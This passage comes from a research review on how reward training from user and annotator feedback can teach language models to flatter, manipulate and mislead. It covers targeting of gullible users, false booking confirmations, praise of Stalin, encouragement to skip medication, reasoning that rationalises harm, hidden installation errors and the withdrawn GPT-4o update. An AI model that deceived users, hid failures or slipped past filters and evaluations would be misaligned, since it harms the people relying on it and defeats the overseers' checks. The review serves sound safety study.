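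In the political setting, the users were liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right. The model guessed their views from their questions and agreed with those views, however extreme. For example, it praised Stalin when a user asked whether violence was sometimes necessary in politics.

The booking tool always fails, and the model learned three ways to avoid admitting it. It claimed success, questioned whether the user should make the trip, or carried on as if it had never called the tool, for example by asking for more details. It also learned to ignore instructions in the simulated error messages, such as not to provide false information.

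The fourth setting, advice on actions, comes closest to the theory of influence in earlier sections, because the chatbot gains by changing what the user does. Users are undecided about a harmful action, such as a transplant patient who wonders whether to skip a dose of their anti-rejection drug. After the chatbot replies, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead. Users who go ahead report that it felt wonderful, and they tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks and encourage the harmful choice. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead to better ratings so consistently.

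Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In follow-up therapy runs, the share of conversations with exploitable users that a judge model classed as harmful reached 100% on the worst topics. The judge was less consistent on milder topics such as overspending, where it classed encouragement as harmful only if its input also showed that the user was gullible.

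The speed surprised the researchers, because safety training had made the most rewarding replies rare. They think KTO learned from how small differences among acceptable replies affected the ratings. A model trained only on advice about actions also lied consistently when they tested it on bookings, so what it had learned carried over to another kind of conversation.

As with Llama, problematic behaviour rose significantly in three of Google's Gemma-2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), although the researchers had spent less effort tuning the training for these models.

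### Picking out the exploitable users

All the users in those first experiments could be exploited. This is plausible for bookings, since no user can see the failed tool call, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement they will regret. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of exploitable users and others. Each user had a profile, like the memory that some chatbots keep. The profiles described exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

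Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else normal advice. It treated them about as badly as when exploitable users were much more common. In one demonstration, the model responded to two versions of a user called Mateo, one independent and one gullible. Each had lost his temper with a colleague and with his wife. The model praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

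To see why reward favours this, suppose that 98% of users give +1 for honest advice and −1 for flattery, and that the other 2% do the opposite.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Flatter everyone | −0.98 + 0.02 = −0.96 |
| Be honest with everyone | 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 |
| Flatter only the 2% | 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00 |

Targeting earns only 0.04 more than honesty, but it is still the best policy if the model can tell users apart. With these rewards, flattery is worthwhile only if the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. If 2% of users are exploitable, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to justify flattery. The profiles probably supplied clues that strong, because the researchers had them written to distinguish exploitable users from the rest.

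Williams and colleagues also tried weaker clues about which users were exploitable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had learned to exploit users described as gullible, perhaps because that description makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, there were no profiles and the users' opening messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to tell the users apart after one message but managed it after two. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out who was exploitable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

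These follow-ups are weaker evidence than they seem, because half of the users in them were exploitable. With an even split and the rewards above, any clue that is even slightly more common among exploitable users makes flattery worthwhile. Nobody has shown that a subtle clue would be enough when only 2% of users are exploitable.

The researchers also suggest that the number of exploitable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training text. Similarly, it may need only enough examples of exploitable users to recognise them. If so, a large product is at greater risk than a small one with the same mix of customers, as long as there are clues that distinguish exploitable users from the rest.

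### When the model can't see what users want

A chatbot often has no profile of its user. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, using a newer model, a different RL algorithm and a different reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in RLVER, an existing system for making chatbots more empathetic, which bases the reward on a simulated user's emotional state at the end of a dialogue. In RLVER's standard mix of users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied this share from 0 to 50% and hid each user's goal from the model.

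They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The researchers counted a reply as an endorsement if it cleared the poster without mentioning anything they did wrong. Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters at fault and 61% of the others.

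Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised endorsement of at-fault posters by about 3 points according to one judge model and 4 according to another. Training with no validation-seekers left it at 34% to 36%. The model also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault, so the researchers asked whether it had become worse at telling the two groups apart or simply more willing to endorse anyone. Signal detection theory separates these with two quantities:

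d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses, F is the same share for at-fault posters, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model treats the two groups more differently. A lower c means it endorses posters more readily, regardless of fault. The rates before training give a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07.

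On the first judge's labels, raising the share of validation-seekers by 50 points lowered c, the model's threshold for endorsing a poster, by 0.46. It also raised d′, the model's ability to distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't, by 0.12. The model endorsed both groups more readily, including people who had asked it to tell them directly if they were in the wrong. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they made this request and by 13 when they didn't.

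When the researchers let the model see each user's goal during training, it mostly learned to target posters who said they wanted validation. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with at-fault posters who stated other goals. So Williams and colleagues' targeting result held in this new setting, but only when the model could see what users wanted.

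Zhang and colleagues point out that training seldom sampled replies that challenged the user. People who would have preferred a challenge therefore had few chances to reward one. This may explain why the bar was lowered even though the calculation with invented numbers favours honesty towards everyone when most users prefer it and the model can't tell users apart.

The size of the effect varied a good deal. In two runs with the standard mix, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by 13 points in one and 6 in the other. Zhang and colleagues also checked released models that other groups had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones endorsed such posters more than their base models did. But the researchers had predicted that two of the models would show the effect, and only one clearly did. The models also differ from their base models in many ways besides the mix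 of users, so this comparison can't identify the cause.

### Safety data and filters

In response to these results, Williams and colleagues tried both keeping harmful conversations out of training and outweighing them with good ones. They first mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, hoping to make the model less likely to try harmful replies at all. This helped little, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

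They then had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. One version of this filter answered a general question about harm, and another followed a list of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2. They also tried using vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of different versions didn't reliably add up when they were combined.

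In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. The original model reported a technical problem. The model trained on approval invented dates and a price of $50. The model trained with the filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer before buying a pass. This may be worse for the user than a false booking, because the user would eventually discover a false booking but might never learn that the search had failed.

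The filter missed this behaviour even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool calls and that hiding an error was deceptive. It also missed much of the bad advice on actions.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter failed for a different reason. It caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned the harmful behaviour from those that passed. Suppose the filter vetoes conversations with a harm score above 2, and users rate replies scoring 1.9 higher than replies scoring 1.5. Training then reinforces whatever sets the higher-rated replies apart, such as a little more encouragement, and that trend can continue past 2. Williams and colleagues report that the filter eventually vetoed almost every therapy conversation, but the model kept producing the vetoed behaviour.

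If this explanation is right, a developer has to consider which harmless replies users prefer, as well as remove the harmful ones. A veto rate close to 100% would at least be an obvious warning that something had gone wrong, but the filter vetoed few of the booking model's replies.

### Why standard tests missed it

A developer might also try to catch a harmful model by testing it before release. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two existing tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's stated opinion changes the accuracy of the model's answers to quiz questions. The second measures whether the model gives more positive feedback on a poem, argument or solution when the user says they like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with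 at least one toxic completion. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data mixed in | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
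| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests detected a little of the change in the political setting and in the therapy setting where every user was exploitable. They detected none in the booking model or in the therapy model that targeted 2% of users. Safety data mainly improved the test results of the model that had trained on it, which scored better than the original on all three tests but still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

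Part of the reason is that the test questions don't include the profile of an exploitable user. A reader suggested adding such a profile, and one of the researchers guessed that the scores would then get much worse. But adding a profile would help only if the developer already knew which clue to put in it, and the favourite-colour experiment suggests that the clue could be almost anything.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in a model that didn't target anyone. It scored within about 4 points of the original model on a standard set of sycophancy tests, but its endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by between 6 and 25 points. Another existing test counted a reply as validating if it was warm, even when it also told the poster what they had done wrong.

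### Reasoning that defends the trained behaviour

Written reasoning could in principle expose a manipulative model or give it a chance to reconsider. For the scratchpad experiment mentioned in the first section, Williams and colleagues used a model that had been trained, without a scratchpad, on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were exploitable. They gave it the same user with two different profiles. He was a restaurant owner three days into giving up methamphetamine who was struggling to stay awake at work. When his profile described him as independent, the model wrote in its scratchpad about the dangers of relapse, but when the profile described him as gullible, it wrote that he needed a small dose to keep his job.

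To see how far this would go, they wrote a profile for a user who had never taken the drug, and added that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. Only one of 20 responses advised him not to take the drug. Others said the doctors were wrong, and one misread the profile as predicting that he would die without the drug. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding arguments for what they already want to do.

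They got these examples by prompting the model to keep asking itself why it held each goal. Milder prompts had produced only vague answers, so some of the stated motives may be products of the prompt. The scratchpad could also change the behaviour it was meant to explain. Giving the booking model a scratchpad stopped it from inventing information, as it typically did without one, but it still didn't mention the error.

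Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied the same pattern with reasoning switched on throughout training. They used the same Llama model and a similar method, generating 16 replies to each prompt and training on the best and the worst. They rewarded compliance with harmful requests in one setting and a harmless tendency in each of the other four, such as preferring safe options to risky ones or a later payoff to an immediate one. They then tested each model with written principles that called for the opposite of the rewarded behavior.

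In all five settings, the models followed the principles less as training went on, and their reasoning increasingly distorted the principles to justify what training had rewarded. So the rationalising doesn't seem to be specific to manipulation, and may arise whenever a model's instructions conflict with its training. It can also mislead a small model monitoring for violations. Another language model judged the quality of the reasoning from 1 to 5. When one of the researchers independently rated 50 examples, 46 of the ratings were within a point of the judge's.

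### Simulated users and real ones

None of these models learned from real people. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying a model and collecting feedback would have been very costly, and might have been unethical in settings like these. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users resemble the exploitable ones. Some probably do, since people like replies that confirm their views and often rate a reply before its consequences appear. But the experiments can't show how many such users there are, or how easily a model could recognise them. (The next section describes experiments with paid human raters.)

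The conversations were also very short, with the model rated on one reply in the therapy and political settings and on two in the others. When the researchers trained on conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with training on the shorter ones. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but their experiments provide no evidence about slower strategies, such as making someone dependent on a chatbot over several weeks. RLVER's reward comes at the end of a dialogue, but Zhang and colleagues tested their trained models on single replies.

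Better training methods wouldn't fix the simulated users, which may become less realistic as conversations get longer. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared them with people and found that human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. Simulated users were highly sycophantic from their first response and became more so, whereas people changed only gently. Models tended to become more sycophantic when a person did, but less sycophantic when a simulated user did.

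These differences could bias the results in either direction. A simulated user who agrees too readily may reward flattery that a person would recognize, which would make manipulation look easier to learn than it is. But if people and models encourage each other's sycophancy, a long conversation with a real user could go further wrong than the simulation predicts.

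## Does training on annotators' ratings teach models to mislead?

Annotators ought to be harder to exploit than users, since a model can't tailor a trick to any one of them. But they work quickly and often can't check what they read, so they may rate an answer that only looks right as highly as a correct one.

### Being right and looking right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes this gap with three rewards. The oracle reward, R*, measures what developers really want, such as a correct answer. Determining it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training. The human reward, R^human, is one person's judgment, made in limited time. The training reward, R^train, is a cheap automatic approximation of that judgment, usually produced by a reward model.

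A model can exploit R^train without fooling anybody. For example, a summariser trained on an automatic score learned to write high-scoring summaries that were barely readable. A trick that raises both R^train and R^human while R* stays the same is more dangerous. It is also harder to learn, because the model trains only against R^train and the trick has to work on real people too. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models learn such tricks in ordinary training, when nobody has asked for deception.

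They chose two tasks for which a computer can calculate R*. In the reading task, the model gets a question with two possible answers about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It picks one answer and argues for it. In the programming task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the problem's unit tests, which are automatic checks of the program's output. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

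The reading task had two versions of R^train. One was a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments. The other was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two models. In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

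People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The 35 reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 programming evaluators, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

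| Setting | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in every setting, but correctness barely improved. In the first setting, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance, although the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection. Laziness doesn't explain the errors, because evaluators used the full three minutes allowed for reading regardless of which model they were judging, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

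The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently for one answer, using made-up statistics or selected quotations, and its logical errors were harder to spot. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the logic. In one case its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

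As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on R*. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with R^train. This suggests that flaws in the training reward caused the problem and RL with an accurate reward would largely avoid it.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally meant to build on the reading experiment. When they inspected its code, they found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). Without the story, a reward model can reward an argument for sounding right but cannot check whether the answer is right.

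The model in training was missing information too. The code cut the model's input to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model that can't work out the answer can do little except guess and argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

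They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. To do this, they switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 couldn't take such long inputs. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

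The December 2025 version of Chandna and colleagues' critique includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend the missing information as a deliberate way to imitate flawed supervision, since a person with little time can't check every argument against a long text. They also point out that popular RL software commonly truncates inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. They stand by the word "unintended" because they neither prompted the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception.

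The defence is stronger for the reward model than for the model in training. Hurried raters miss things, and a reward model that imitates them will too. But the evaluators in the human study could check a quotation against the passage, and the reward models weren't given the passage. Cutting the story for the model in training mostly removes the honest way of earning reward. It doesn't imitate a hurried judge, and a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them.

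However, the re-examination covered only one of the three settings and included no human study. The new model still answered 28% of the questions incorrectly, and nobody measured how convincing people found those answers.

Chandna and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that changes one part of a system to see what it contributes. They brought back the shortened stories and again withheld the story from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the changed prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but reward hacking, which they define here as reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. Truncation alone therefore can't explain the original result, although they describe the hacking as "entirely due" to the missing information. The newer model, the changed prompts or both must also have mattered, but the researchers did not test these separately. One possibility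 is that the new prompts told the reward model to discount quotations that didn't match the story, which would make invented evidence less useful.

Their definition of reward hacking also leaves out part of what the human study measured. Accuracy in the original experiment fell by only about two points. Under this definition, a model whose accuracy stays at 50% isn't reward hacking, even if it learns to make its wrong answers much more convincing.

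The programming result has held up better, because nobody has rerun the experiment with its flaws fixed. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. But the result rests on ten evaluators and a reward based on only two easy tests.

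The human study still shows that tricks a model learns to exploit an automatic reward can also fool people. It doesn't show that standard RLHF teaches such tricks by default, which was the paper's more important claim. In the corrected reading task, the model had an honest way to earn its reward, and it became more accurate. Chandna and colleagues accept that feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback (the next section describes one). They question how often it happens when the ratings come from annotators.

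### Raters who see only part of what happened

Neither team tested what may be the most realistic case, in which the model has all the information but the rater doesn't. An assistant that runs commands on a computer, for example, may see thousands of lines of output that its rater never reads. Lang, Foote and colleagues analyse this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024).

Let G(s) be the true value to the rater of a sequence of events s. The rater sees only an observation o of those events, and uses it to form a belief B(s′ | o) about what happened. If the observation depends only on the events, the value the rater assigns is

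G_obs(s) = Σ_{s′} B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′)

G_obs is the average value of everything the rater thinks might have happened, weighted by how likely each possibility seems. Standard RLHF treats ratings as if they reflected G, the value of what actually happened, so it trains the policy to maximise the expected value of G_obs.

In one of their examples, an assistant has to install some software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. To see why it might do so, suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a working installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −8 because the user will find it harder to fix. Doing nothing is worth 0, and half of all attempts succeed. A success always appears in the log. When the log is empty, the rater assigns probability q to the assistant having hidden a failure and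 1 − q to it never having tried.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides any error | 1 | 5 − 4q |
| Does nothing | 0 | −8q |

Hiding errors earns the best rating whenever q is below 0.625. A rater who suspects a hidden failure a quarter of the time would value this policy at 4, when its true value is 1. The same rater would judge correctly if the log were complete, so the mistake isn't due to carelessness.

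Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with the policy that is actually best, it makes the rater overestimate the outcome by more on average and looks better as a result. In the other failure they describe, overjustification, a policy reduces how much the rater underestimates the outcome but makes the actual outcome worse. For instance, if a rater doubts that a silent installation worked, the assistant may print a long log, which leaves the rater better informed but worse off because they would rather not read it.

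Their Theorem 4.5 applies when the events fully determine what the rater sees. In that case, a policy that is best according to the ratings but not in truth must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best in truth but not according to the ratings. The theorem doesn't establish how often ratings and truth disagree in practice, and they would not disagree if the rater were an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaved.

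Developers might try to correct for what raters can't see. In the simplest case, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes training the reward model on the same limited view that the rater had, because a reward model trained on the full record can learn to associate hidden errors with good ratings. But Lang and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs may not be enough. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. The developer therefore can't tell from the ratings how much the rater would value each kind of success, and could still infer a reward that favours hiding errors.

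Liang, Hu and colleagues (*Machine Bullshit*, 2025) tested language models in a similar situation, a simulated shop where the assistant may know a product's features but the buyer sees only its price. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded buyers' immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about the feature a buyer wanted, the share of replies claiming the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the assistant knew the feature was missing or unsuitable, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

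The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. They concluded that it hadn't become much more confused about the products, but that its claims no longer followed its beliefs. The reward in this experiment was closer to user feedback than to an annotator's verdict, and the setup gave the model an obvious incentive to please the buyer because the buyer couldn't check its claims.

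Timing can also limit what a rater knows. In the human study in *RLHS* (2025), buyers rated an assistant right after deciding whether to buy a product. They rated the assistant again after learning more about the product, which they could then return. An annotator who rates a recommendation without ever using the product gives only the first kind of rating.

### Do raters prefer to hear agreement?

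Even raters who have all the facts can reward the wrong thing if they prefer replies that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in human comparisons of replies that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They scored each pair of replies on 23 features and used a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted which reply people chose. With other features held equal, people tended to prefer the reply that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this match was consistently one of the most predictive features. People also tended to prefer the more truthful reply.

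Those findings helped make human preferences a common explanation for sycophancy, but agreeing with someone is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a language-model grader that also checked whether each user's claim was valid. They applied it to Anthropic's comparisons (HH-RLHF), Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection of ratings by annotators in five countries.

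| Ratings | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one reply agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap between the outer columns was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so people slightly preferred the less agreeable replies.

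Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally prefer agreement. That seems right as a description of the ratings, but they didn't train models on them. A model could learn from many valid claims that agreement is rewarded, then agree with false claims too. Training could also turn a small preference in the data into a larger one in the model.

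Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when that happens. RLHF usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution gives each reply y the probability

π_β(y) = π_base(y) e^{βr(y)} / Z

where π_base(y) is the original model's probability, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures the strength of optimisation, so a higher β means that training follows the reward further from the original model.

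Suppose a user states something false, the original model agrees 30% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction 59% of the time, as they did on average for all claims in the first two datasets. In the standard model of comparisons, that preference implies a reward gap of ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^{0.36β}, so the model would agree about 38% of the time when β is 1 and 72% when β is 5. A model that already corrects nearly everyone would change much less. If it originally agreed only 1% of the time, a β of 5 would raise this to about 6%.

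This calculation gives every agreeing reply the same reward, but in reality rewards vary, and the highest ones matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose that corrections always earn 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies earn 0.5 and one in ten earns 3. Agreement earns less on average (0.75) than corrections, so weak optimisation makes it slightly rarer. But stronger optimisation, with β at 1, raises agreement from 30% to about 36%, because training favours the few agreeing replies that earn 3. A developer who compares only average rewards could miss this increase.

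In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and caused models' behaviour to drift in every configuration they tried. Together with the Meta audit, this suggests that training on annotators' ratings can produce sycophancy even if most annotators have no strong preference for it. The amount depends on the mix of claims in the data, the original model and how hard the developer optimises.

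Replacing the annotators with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness penalised replies that challenged the user's position, and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each set of instructions, they trained one copy of a small Llama model to satisfy it and another to satisfy its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to satisfy the instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to satisfy the opposites.

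The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. The three-point gap between the two groups is also smaller than the effect of placing a matching user profile before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 existing models. But the gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so a longer run might have widened it further.

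## Has it happened in deployed chatbots?

A chatbot that flatters its users may have learned to from their ratings, but its prompt, the character it plays or imitation could also explain the flattery. Blaming reward training for what a product did requires evidence both that the product unduly influenced people and that the reward caused the behaviour. Companies hold most of the evidence about causes, but OpenAI and Meta have published some of theirs.

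### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, briefly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more technical detail. OpenAI trains its models by RL on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included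 changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example of how this could happen, the primary signal scores an honest reply at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 5 and 9. If thumbs make up a tenth of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, at 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up four tenths, the flattering reply does, at 7.2 to 6.8. Only the weights have changed, so checking each signal separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

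OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Users seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test, which gives different people different versions of a product. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release the model measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

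The A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured what training had just optimised. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the metrics it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company says the new prompt reduced much of the negative impact. This suggests that instructions can offset trained behaviour, but it doesn't suggest that a prompt caused the behaviour.

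OpenAI, which had access to the internal data, named user ratings as a likely cause of sycophancy in its own product. But it called this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes. Memory is another possible explanation. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Reward training is therefore the most likely cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown how much the ratings contributed.

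The evidence of harm to users is harder to connect to the update. OpenAI described the model's replies but gave no figures for their effect on people. In June 2025, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* on people who had developed delusions while talking to ChatGPT, and her article prompted Georgetown Law to publish a *Tech Brief* about sycophancy and the April update. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the allegation concerns earlier versions of the model.

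### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta ran the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive hearts. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

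| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have one. The most heavily optimised chatbot exploited this pattern, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues call the goodbyes reward hacking. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The most visible change, though, was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in conversations about role-play, relationships and companionship.

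This is strong evidence that a reward built from real users' reactions can change how a deployed chatbot behaves, because the three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. The 9.7% increase is less certain than the 28% one because its margin of error barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent many.

It is unclear whether the extra goodbyes earned any hearts. They may have raised only the reward model's score, as did the unreadable summaries that an earlier summariser learned to write. The researchers didn't measure users' beliefs or decisions, so there is no evidence that these chatbots unduly influenced anyone, and a needless goodbye is more of a nuisance than a manipulation. More worryingly, the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals.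 Meta relied on the other rewards to make up for these flaws.

A chatbot rewarded for long conversations instead of hearts would be expected to produce fewer goodbyes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system at Chai Research, which runs a companion app. A reward model trained on signals from user interactions scored the chatbot's candidate replies, and the system rejected those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. As in the political persuasion experiments that chose the best of 12 replies, the selection left the language model's weights unchanged. The results show that optimising for engagement can keep real people talking, but not whether they stayed because the chatbot was better company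 or because it pressured them.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

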